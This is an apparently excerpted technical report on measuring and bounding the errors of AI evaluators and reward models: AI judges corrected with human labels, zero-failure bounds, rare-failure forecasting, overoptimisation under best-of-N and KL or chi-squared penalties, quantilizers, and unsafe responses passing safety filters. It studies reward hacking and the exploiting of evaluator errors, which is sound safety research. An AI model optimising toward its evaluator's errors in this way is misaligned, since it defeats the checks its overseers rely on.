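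For every 15 proposals in *TASTE*, each researcher spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion, or ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses peer review instead. It contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, each labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness. The sample is much larger, but the reviewers scored finished papers, so a low score may reflect a badly executed study rather than an unsound idea.

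### Correcting an AI judge with human labels

An AI judge is cheap enough to score every output, and a small sample of human labels can correct for its mistakes. The classic correction uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of unsafe outputs it flags) and its specificity (the share of safe outputs it passes).

Suppose 0.1% of a system's outputs are unsafe, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Out of 100,000 outputs, the judge will on average produce these results:

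| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Passed | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

About 96% of the flags are false, even though the judge classifies 98% of all outputs correctly. Counting every flagged output as unsafe would give an unsafe rate of 2.1%, about twenty times the true rate.

To correct this, write p for the true share of unsafe outputs, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-flag rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. The share of outputs that the judge flags is then

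q = p·s + (1 − p)·f,

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

Here p = (0.02088 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 0.001, which is correct.

Because q and f are nearly equal, a small error in f has a large effect on the difference between them. If testers measured f as 1.9% instead of 2%, they would estimate that 0.21% of outputs are unsafe, more than double the true rate. If they measured it as 2.1%, the estimate would be negative. Measuring f to within 0.1 percentage points takes human labels for about 75,000 safe outputs. For failures this rare, testers would get a better estimate by labelling 75,000 random outputs without a judge. They would find about 75 unsafe ones and know p to within about 0.02 percentage points.

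The correction is also wrong if the judge's error rates change. A judge might wrongly flag 0.5% of small talk and 10% of medical advice, so its overall false-positive rate changes with the mix of topics. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both error rates in its estimation procedure and lets them differ between regions of the output space. This reduces the problem if the labelled sample has enough cases in each region.

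Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a more general method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. The judge scores a large number N of outputs, and people label a smaller random sample of n. The estimate is

(average judge score over the N outputs) + (average of label minus judge score over the n outputs).

The second average estimates the judge's bias, and adding it removes the bias whatever its cause. A poor judge therefore widens the confidence interval without making it misleading. When N is very large, the variance of the estimate is the variance of "label minus judge score" divided by n. With human labels alone, it would be the variance of the label divided by n. The judge helps only if "label minus judge score" varies less than the label, and in the example above it varies about twenty times more.

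A weighted version of the method avoids this loss by multiplying the judge's scores by a factor that shrinks when the judge is uninformative. The best factor reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. The next table applies this to three invented cases.

| Case | Judge | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of a model's answers are correct | Right on 90% of answers | 64% |
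| 90% of a model's answers are correct | Right on 90% of answers | 39% |
| 0.1% of outputs are unsafe | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 98% | 4% |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. This limit applies to the case with a 90% accurate model and a 90% accurate judge. The result matters most for the strongest models, because developers have no stronger judge to use.

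When failures are rare, testers learn more from the same number of human labels if they treat flagged and passed outputs separately. Labelling all 2,088 flagged outputs would find the 90 unsafe ones among them. The remaining uncertainty would be about the 97,912 outputs the judge passed, and only checking those can reduce it.

### What zero observed failures establishes

Suppose people check 3,000 randomly chosen outputs from those the judge passed and find none unsafe. This is the likeliest result, since only about one in 10,000 is unsafe. It sets an upper limit on the failure rate, which a short calculation gives:

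1. If a share p of outputs is unsafe, the probability of finding none in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Any larger p would make a clean result less likely than that.
3. Taking logarithms, n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
4. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If testers check n outputs and find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit rises to 4.7/n if they find one failure and 6.3/n if they find two. With 3,000 checks and no failures, the limit is 0.1%, so up to 98 of the outputs the judge passed could be unsafe, when the true number is 10. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁶ takes 3 million checks with no failures. At one minute per check, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person.

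Butler and Finelli made a similar argument about software for aircraft and other life-critical systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). At a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. One copy of the software would need about 342,000 years, and 10,000 copies running side by side would need 34 years. They concluded that testing can't establish such rates in a practical amount of time. Guarantees about AI over long horizons can require failure rates this low. AI developers have the advantage that a model can produce millions of outputs in a day, but a human has to check each one, which limits how many they can test.

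The rule of three applies only to independent checks. If 3,000 test prompts are ten paraphrases each of 300 scenarios, and the evaluator treats all paraphrases of a scenario alike, the testers have made only 300 independent checks, and the upper limit on the error rate is 1%.

It also needs checkers who recognise a failure when they see one. If they miss 10% of failures at random, the limit rises only from 3/n to 3.3/n. If they miss every failure of some kind, such as a subtle flaw in a cryptographic program, no number of clean checks limits how often that kind occurs. Checkers can also report failures that aren't there. At one false report per 10,000 checks, 3 million checks would produce 300 false reports, and someone would have to re-examine all of them before claiming a clean result.

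Finally, the rule limits how often errors occur, but a theorem usually requires a bound on their size. Testers can derive a size bound from the frequency bound if scores have a fixed range. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and testers count any gap above 0.05 between the evaluator and the truth as a failure. After 3,000 clean checks, the rule implies that at most 0.1% of outputs have a larger gap, and no gap can exceed 1. The mean squared error is then at most 0.05² + 0.001 × 1 = 0.0035, so the root mean squared error is at most 0.06. A theorem can use this as an average error bound for the distribution the checks came from, but the worst-case error could still be 1.

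### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A clean check shows only that a query caused no failure on one occasion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes how to learn more from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that does so once in 10,000 attempts will almost always look safe in a single trial. Repeated sampling can reveal the failure, and if the behaviour is a specific piece of text, developers can calculate its probability directly from the model.

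The method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in the test set to forecast how the maximum will grow as the number of queries rises. It relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Each probability p is transformed to −ln(−ln p), because on that scale the expected maximum rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries.

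An invented example shows how quickly the largest elicitation probability can grow with the number of queries. Suppose it is about 1.4 in a million among 100 queries and about 1.2 in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The transformed values are −2.6 and −2.2, so each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.4. For a million queries, the forecast is −1.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 7%. A test of 1,000 queries, each tried once, would probably show no failures, yet a million queries would probably include one that elicits a failure about 7% of the time.

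The forecasts successfully predicted when behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions would emerge, across up to a thousand times as many queries as the tests used. The rule of three doesn't allow extrapolation nearly that far. But the method does so by assuming a shape for the tail of the distribution, and a forecast has no guaranteed limit if that shape is wrong. The paper lists possible improvements, including checking how well each distribution fits, checking whether the test set captures the tail, and estimating uncertainty.

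The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the test queries. According to the paper, this should hold for many risks if developers build test sets from past usage or small trial releases. It would not hold for a failure with a separate cause, such as a trigger phrase that appears in none of the test queries, because such a failure does not affect the probabilities that the forecast starts from.

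To apply the method to an evaluator, testers would treat overrating a response by more than the margin as the unwanted behaviour. They would need the true value of every sampled response. A program can detect a particular string of text, but a person would have to examine each response to detect most evaluator errors, and repeated sampling would multiply the work.

### Searching for the worst error

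Every method so far draws cases at random or from a fixed collection. In adversarial search, testers or programs look for exploits instead. A single confirmed output that the evaluator overrates by 0.85 shows, without any sampling argument, that the worst-case error is at least 0.85. Any theorem that requires a smaller worst-case error over a set containing that output then doesn't apply.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that this search failed with its particular methods and budget. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, points out that the success of attacks on safety measures depends on the number of attempts, the assumed attacker, the judge and the defences. A report that testers found no exploit means little without those details. Only an exhaustive search or a proof that covers every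 case gives an upper limit on the evaluator's error, and there are far too many possible text responses to search them all.

Testers can measure how well a search finds an evaluator's errors by planting some. Suppose they alter an evaluator so that it overrates 20 known kinds of bad output, and a separate team finds 18 of them. If the team then finds no errors in the unaltered evaluator, that is some evidence that it has few. The result still doesn't justify a specific margin for the evaluator's error, since real errors may be harder to find than planted ones.

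Search and forecasting have complementary weaknesses, since a search may find strange inputs that no user would enter and a forecast may miss inputs that only a determined attacker would try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* notes that both rest on assumptions about generalisation, and argues that developers can make better decisions by weighing one against the other.

### Reusing a test set

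All of these limits hold for an evaluator that developers chose before looking at the test results. But developers often test many versions and keep the best, which makes the chosen evaluator look more accurate than it is. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to evaluators instead of policies.

For a fixed list of candidates, the repair is cheap. Suppose developers test K evaluators on the same n cases and keep one that makes no errors. For any single evaluator with error rate p, the probability of a clean result is at most e^(−pn), so the probability that any of the K evaluators with an error rate of at least p gets one is at most K·e^(−pn). Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

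ln(20K)/n.

With one candidate (K = 1), this limit is the rule of three, 3/n. With 1,000 candidates it is 9.9/n, so the testers need about 3.3 times as many cases to get the same limit.

The error bound grows faster when developers use each result to design the next version. If each result is only "better" or "worse", there are 2ᵏ possible histories after k results, and each could have led to a different evaluator. Putting K = 2ᵏ into the formula gives about (3 + 0.69k)/n, which is 72/n after 100 rounds. If developers see exact scores, there are even more possible histories.

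Dwork and colleagues addressed this problem in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015) by placing an algorithm between the developers and the held-out data. When developers submit a question, such as the accuracy of a new version, the algorithm compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so the developers learn nothing new about the held-out cases. Otherwise it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. This keeps the held-out set valid for many more questions, though not for an unlimited number, and it works only if developers can't see the held-out data directly.

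Public benchmarks don't offer this protection. Leading reward models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Harder prompts and the lower score expected from random guessing explain part of this drop. But Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions correlated less for other developers' reward models than for their own, and they suggest that some developers may have fitted their models to the first version.

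Readers often can't tell how much of a reported difference is due to chance. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Margins that each method can support

In the table, n is the number of cases with human labels. The margins assume that developers chose the evaluator before the test.

| Method | Kind of error estimated | Distribution | Smallest margin it can support |
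|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with held-out labels | Average error, usually in ranking | The benchmark's prompts and responses | The labels' own error rate, plus up to about 1/√n for sampling error |
| AI judge corrected with human labels | Average error or failure rate | The outputs from which testers drew the labelled sample | The margin from human labels alone, reached with a share ρ² fewer labels |
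| Zero failures in n checks | Rate of errors above a chosen size | Independent draws from the tested distribution | 3/n, so 10⁻⁶ takes 3 million checks |
| Extrapolation to rare failures | Highest failure probability among many queries | The test queries' distribution, extended into its tail | No guaranteed margin; forecasts reach up to 1,000 times as many queries |
| Adversarial search | Lower limit on the worst-case error | None; the search chooses the cases | None, unless the search covers every case |

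## How selecting for high scores enlarges the error

Selecting or training a system for high scores shifts its outputs away from those on which testers measured the evaluator's error, and the error is usually larger on the new outputs. The increase depends on how strong the selection is and how the errors are distributed.

### True value plus noise

The optimizer's curse affects single outputs as well as policies. If an output's score is its true value plus an independent error that averages zero, a top-scoring output probably scored high partly because its error was positive, so it is more likely than a random output to be overrated.

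Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect for normally distributed values and errors. If both average zero,

expected true value = score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)).

With standard deviations of 1 for the true value and 0.5 for the error, the fraction is 1/1.25 = 0.8. An output that scores 3 is then worth 2.4 on average.

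The table compares this evaluator with one that scores 999 out of 1,000 outputs exactly and overrates the other by 10. The second evaluator has the lower root mean squared error, 0.32 against 0.5. All entries are averages for the output that best-of-N selects.

| N | Evaluator 1: score | Evaluator 1: true value | Evaluator 2: true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 1.52 |
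| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.44 | 1.50 |

With evaluator 1, the overrating grows from 0.34 at N = 10 to 0.86 at N = 10,000, but the true value keeps rising. A fifth of the score gained through selection is noise, and selection does no other damage.

With evaluator 2, a sample of 1,000 contains one badly overrated output on average, and best-of-N returns it whenever it is present. A sample of 10,000 contains about ten, and best-of-N returns the best of those ten, so drawing 10,000 outputs gives about the same result as drawing 10. Testers who checked 100 random outputs would have a 90% chance of finding no errors.

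### A bound for best-of-N

Huang and colleagues proved how far best-of-N can fall short of a comparison policy, such as the best policy that the reference policy covers reasonably well. Let C be the comparison policy's coverage coefficient, ε the evaluator's root mean squared error under the reference policy, and R the range of the reward. Ignoring constant factors, and provided N is somewhat larger than C,

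shortfall ≤ R·C·ln(R/ε)/N + ε√N.

The first term accounts for the risk that none of the N draws is as good as the comparison policy's responses, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term comes from the evaluator's errors. Best-of-N's own coverage coefficient is at most N, so the coverage inequality derived earlier bounds the expected error on the selected output by ε√N.

Take ε = 0.01, C = 16 and R = 1, so that ln(R/ε) is about 4.6.

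| N | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 380 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 1.00 |

The terms balance at N ≈ 380, where the bound is of order 0.19. At N = 10,000 the bound is vacuous, even though the evaluator's average error is only 1% of the scale. The bound at the best N shrinks roughly as ε^(2/3), so an evaluator with a tenth of the error (ε = 0.001) lowers it only about fourfold.

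Two lower bounds show that this weakness comes from best-of-N itself, not the proof. In one construction, the shortfall is at least of order ε√N, up to logarithmic factors, so it grows with the number of draws. In the other, for every N there is a case with a shortfall of at least order ε^(2/3), even though C stays nearly constant. The floor that applies to every method, √(C·ε²), shrinks in proportion to ε. For an evaluator with ε = 10⁻⁶ and C near 1, the floor is of order 10⁻⁶, while the best-of-N limit is of order 10⁻⁴.

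Best-of-N does better under a stricter coverage condition. If the comparison policy never makes a response more than 16 times as likely as the reference policy does, about 74 draws suffice and the bound falls to roughly 0.09. C = 16 requires only that this ratio average 16, so some responses can be thousands of times more likely under the comparison policy.

### A less greedy selection rule

In best-of-N, the single number N controls both how widely the method searches and how hard it selects. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm they call InferenceTimePessimism. It has a second setting, β, which controls caution, and it works as follows:

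1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) over these responses equals β.
3. Define the weight of any response as max(0, score − λ)/β, so that responses below the cut-off have weight 0.
4. Draw fresh responses one at a time and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. A response with the highest possible score is certain of acceptance.
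5. Return the first accepted response. If N draws pass without one, return one further draw, whatever its score.

For example, suppose there are only four possible responses, all equally likely, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and β is 0.2. The cut-off is 0.4, because the scores exceed it by 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.2. The weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the algorithm returns the top response 75% of the time and the next one 25% of the time. Best-of-N with a large N would nearly always return the top one.

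These weights give the policy that maximises the average score minus a penalty proportional to its coverage coefficient. Increasing the number of draws, N, approximates that policy more closely without making the selection stricter, so the guarantee doesn't get worse.

Again ignoring constants, the shortfall is at most

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β.

Setting β = ε/√C, which is 0.0025 in the example, makes each term 0.04. The bound is therefore of order 0.04, compared with 0.19 for best-of-N, and it matches the floor up to a constant. However, the method needs more computation, since the formula for the required number of draws gives about 4,200, eleven times as many as before. Developers also need to know C and ε to set β. If they set it ten times too high or too low, one of the terms rises to 0.4.

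Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school math problems, with four reward models as evaluators. Best-of-N used 8,192 draws. The table lists the reward models in order of size and shows the change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, the language model Mistral-7B.

| Evaluator | Best-of-N | Pessimistic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
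| GEMMA-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| LLAMA-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the weakest evaluator, heavy selection made the answers worse than no selection, and the pessimistic rule prevented this. The same rule lowered performance by about ten points with the strongest evaluator. In a plot of ARMO-RM's scores for one problem, no incorrect response scored as high as the best correct ones, so there were no top-scoring errors for the rule to guard against.

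The comparison somewhat favours the pessimistic algorithm, because its figures use the best β for each case while N stayed fixed. According to the paper, best-of-N performs about as well when N is well chosen. The theory predicts this. Because answers to these problems are either right or wrong, the ideal policy spreads its probability over the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference policy. This satisfies the stricter coverage condition under which best-of-N is nearly optimal.

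### Measured curves of overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues had measured the effect three years earlier. Collecting enough human judgements to trace the whole curve would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised language models against the proxies and recorded the gold score as each language model moved away from its starting point.

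In both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the fitted curves were

- best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b·d);
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d).

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 draws. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-N curve to data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

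Independent noise like evaluator 1's can't explain the fall, since under that model the true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

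The experiment measured only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, so any gap between the gold model and what people want would be additional. The two models also had the same architecture, and Gao and colleagues caution that correlation between reward models may make the results unrepresentative of human raters.

Overoptimization also occurs without an explicit evaluator. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, and the formula's fitting error was half that of a quadratic curve.

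The other extension concerns the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards. If the KL divergence is at most K and the data contain M comparisons,

average gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. The best of n normal variables exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2·ln n).

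The KL budget should therefore be about ln(pM). With M = 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the second limit is 7.6. Moving further than that from the reference policy can't raise the ceiling. Doubling the ceiling would take about 800 trillion comparisons.

The predicted growth with M fitted experiments well, and R² stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 as the data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The law describes the best average gain that the data can support, so it doesn't limit the damage from a rare exploit. Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts.

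### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers who use RLHF usually keep the trained policy near the reference policy by subtracting a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence between the two policies. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail when the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

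The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to 10/t, keeping their relative proportions. The average score rises by about 10 or more, because a share 10/t of the outputs now scores above t. The KL divergence is roughly

(10/t) × ln(new probability / old probability).

In the table, the old probability of a score above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed one.

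| t | New share of outputs above t | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | C, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

With a light tail, extreme outputs are so rare that making them more common requires a KL divergence of about 10 at every threshold, so a limit of 5 rules out policies that do this. With a heavy tail, the required divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises. If the true value is light-tailed, its average hardly changes when the KL divergence is near zero, so almost all of the rise in score comes from error.

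The result is weaker than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Kwa and colleagues use the term for a failure to improve on the reference policy, and the policy in the last row behaves like the reference policy on 99,999 outputs in 100,000. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds one depends on how it proceeds. A small KL divergence still gives no assurance that the rare outputs are safe.

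Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value can be arbitrarily high, then the true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They also give a counterexample in which the errors depend on the true value. True values follow a standard normal distribution, and the evaluator is exact except on mediocre outputs, whose true values are between −1 and 1. On those, it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every true value, but an extremely high score is far more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large error than from an excellent one. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore drives the average true value of the selected outputs back to zero.

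To see which case applies in practice, the team measured the scores that two reward models assigned to text. One model was based on Pythia 1.4B and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. Pythia's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on 16,000 texts from a chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The team also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35, so this search found no way to gain a lot of score at a low KL divergence.

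This is modest reassurance, because the team measured scores and inferred the tail of the errors from them, and no search can cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. There seems to be no comparable study of newer reward models. Huang and colleagues' plots of four reward models cover only one mathematics problem, and they show where wrong answers rank but do not test for heavy tails.

Developers can remove heavy tails by capping the score. This does little harm if extreme scores carry no information, but it distorts the objective if real outcomes are extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would have no reason to avoid huge losses if capping gave them the same score as moderate ones.

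### Penalising concentration with χ²

In the heavy-tailed table, C grew ten-thousandfold while the KL divergence fell almost to zero. A penalty on C would therefore have limited this growth, which the KL penalty did not. Such a penalty usually uses the χ² divergence, which equals C − 1. If a policy makes an output a million times more likely, each unit of that output's new probability adds about 14 to the KL divergence and about a million to the χ² divergence.

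A KL penalty can still be adequate when the evaluator's errors are normally distributed. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, add random noise to the scores before taking the highest, which approximates the policy that a KL penalty produces. With such errors and a noise scale of ε/√C, this method also reaches the floor of order √(C·ε²). That noise scale again depends on the unknown C. Their theorem also requires a number of draws that grows exponentially with the reward range R divided by the noise scale. With ε = 0.01, C = 16 and R = 1, the required number of draws is of order e⁴⁰⁴.

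*Correlated Proxies* provides a guarantee with a χ² penalty. It measures the evaluator by r, the correlation between its scores and the true reward under the reference policy. Write g for the policy's gain in average score, and measure gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (g − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and g = 0.9, the true reward rises by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations.

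The bound guarantees an improvement only when g exceeds √((1 − r²)·χ²), and stronger selection makes this condition harder to meet. For best-of-N selection on normally distributed scores, C is about N/2, while g grows only from 1.54 at N = 10 to 3.24 at N = 1,000. The correlation r must therefore exceed 0.67 for N = 10, 0.93 for N = 100 and 0.99 for N = 1,000.

In tasks with many steps, the χ² divergence should compare the situations that two policies reach as well as the actions they choose. *Correlated Proxies* illustrates this with a simulated insulin controller whose evaluator emphasises the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the distribution of actions but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

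The table gives median true rewards from the experiments, where higher is better. The penalty in the third column is the χ² divergence over states and actions. For the chatbot, this reduces to comparing responses.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
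| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

The penalty prevented a collapse in all three tasks, but the insulin controller kept about 86% of the possible improvement and the pandemic policy only about 11%. For the chatbot, a KL penalty reached 16.81, nearly as good as χ². All these figures use the best penalty strength for each task, which the experimenters found by looking at the true reward, so developers without access to it could not do the same.

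Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that has correlation r with the evaluator. They derive that worst case exactly, which gives a tighter bound:

true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²).

In the example above, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.38 to 0.46. However, both bounds become positive at the same value of g, so the tighter bound guarantees more improvement only where the looser one already guaranteed some.

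Both methods need a value for r. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. For each task, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for insulin. This search may find a useful setting, but it doesn't measure the actual correlation. Developers could estimate the correlation from human labels on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, since r is an average over that policy. But raters' mistakes would make a correlation near 0.99 very hard to demonstrate.

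Neither bound applies once a policy does something the reference policy never does, because a correlation measured under the reference policy doesn't limit the true reward for that behavior. Such behavior is hard to prevent in practice. Both methods train a classifier to estimate how much more likely each situation is under the new policy than under the reference policy. Liu and colleagues found that an undertrained classifier let policies visit situations the reference policy never reached, and that longer training substantially reduced these visits.

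### Quantilizers

Another approach does not assume that the evaluator is accurate. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the reference policy's outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1%.

No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost = Σ π(y)·cost(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ π₀(y)·cost(y).

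If the reference policy causes an accident once in a million outputs, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000. This bound doesn't depend on the evaluator, so it would hold even if every accident had a perfect score.

Best-of-N has the same guarantee with N in place of 1/q, since it makes no output more than N times as likely. Under the same guarantee, the quantilizer gets a slightly higher average score. When scores are normally distributed, the top 1% averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and best-of-100 averages 2.51.

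Quantilizing reduces performance by limiting how high the score can go. Lowering q from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the average score only from 2.67 to 3.96 standard deviations, but makes the limit on the accident rate a hundred times looser. A quantilizer also can't find a good output that the reference policy almost never produces.

To choose q sensibly, developers need to know how often the reference policy behaves harmfully. If it does so 1% of the time, the bound for q = 0.01 is 1, which guarantees nothing. If they want a harmful rate of at most one in 10,000 with q = 0.01, they need evidence that the reference policy's rate is at most one in a million, which by the rule of three takes 3 million checks without a failure. They can at least run those checks before any selection, on the same distribution that the bound uses.

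## Errors that coincide with exploits

An evaluator that wrongly approves one output in a thousand may cause harm almost never or nearly every time, depending on where that output ranks in the selection that follows. Errors can fall on high-ranking outputs by chance, but training can also steer a system towards the evaluator's errors. Adding more evaluators helps little if they share the same errors.

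### A filter followed by a ranking

Many systems use two evaluators in sequence. A safety model rejects the responses it scores as unsafe, and a reward model then picks the highest-scoring response from the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analysed this arrangement for best-of-N in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They use "safety hacking" to mean returning an unsafe response that passes the filter.

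The problem can be divided into contamination and amplification. Contamination is the share of unsafe responses among those that pass the filter. Amplification occurs when the reward model picks these unsafe responses at a higher rate than their share.

In their toy problem, 39% of responses are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. Contamination, the unsafe share of the responses that pass, is 2.5%. Safe responses that pass have a true value of 0.8, and unsafe ones that pass have a true value of 0.2. The reward model's errors average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 0.2 for the safe responses and 1.0 for the unsafe ones.

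With N = 1, the method returned an unsafe response 2.3% of the time. With N = 8,192, the rate was 99.96%, and the average true value fell from 0.786 to 0.200. Picking at random among the responses that passed kept the unsafe rate near 2.5% for every N, so drawing more responses did no harm by itself.

A short calculation reproduces the 99.96%:

1. Of 8,192 draws, about 3,195 are safe and pass, and about 82 are unsafe and pass.
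2. The largest of 3,195 normal errors is about 3.55 standard deviations above average, so the best safe response scores about 0.8 + 3.55 × 0.2 = 1.51.
3. An unsafe response needs an error above 1.31 to beat this. That happens 9.5% of the time, so about 8 of the 82 unsafe responses do.
4. The probability that none of them does is about e^(−7.8), or 0.0004.

The same calculation gives an unsafe rate of about 14% at N = 100 and 69% at N = 1,000.

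### When an unsafe choice becomes certain

Write A(t) for the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and gets a reward score above t, and B(t) for the probability that it is unsafe, passes and scores above t. Wachi and colleagues proved that the probability of an unsafe choice approaches 1 if, as N grows, some threshold t that may change with N satisfies both of these conditions:

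- N·A(t) approaches 0, so the sample almost never contains a safe response above the threshold;
- N·B(t) grows without limit, so it almost always contains an unsafe one.

For a fixed N, the probability of an unsafe choice is at least

(1 − N·A(t)) × (1 − e^(−N·B(t)))

for any t at which N·A(t) is below 1. In the toy problem with N = 8,192 and t = 1.7, N·A(t) is about 0.011 and N·B(t) about 5.5, so the probability is at least 98%.

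Conversely, the probability of an unsafe choice is at most N·B(t) + e^(−N·A(t)), which is small if safe responses often exceed a threshold t that unsafe ones rarely reach. Two systems with the same filter and contamination can therefore have opposite outcomes, depending on how their reward models score the few unsafe responses that pass the filter.

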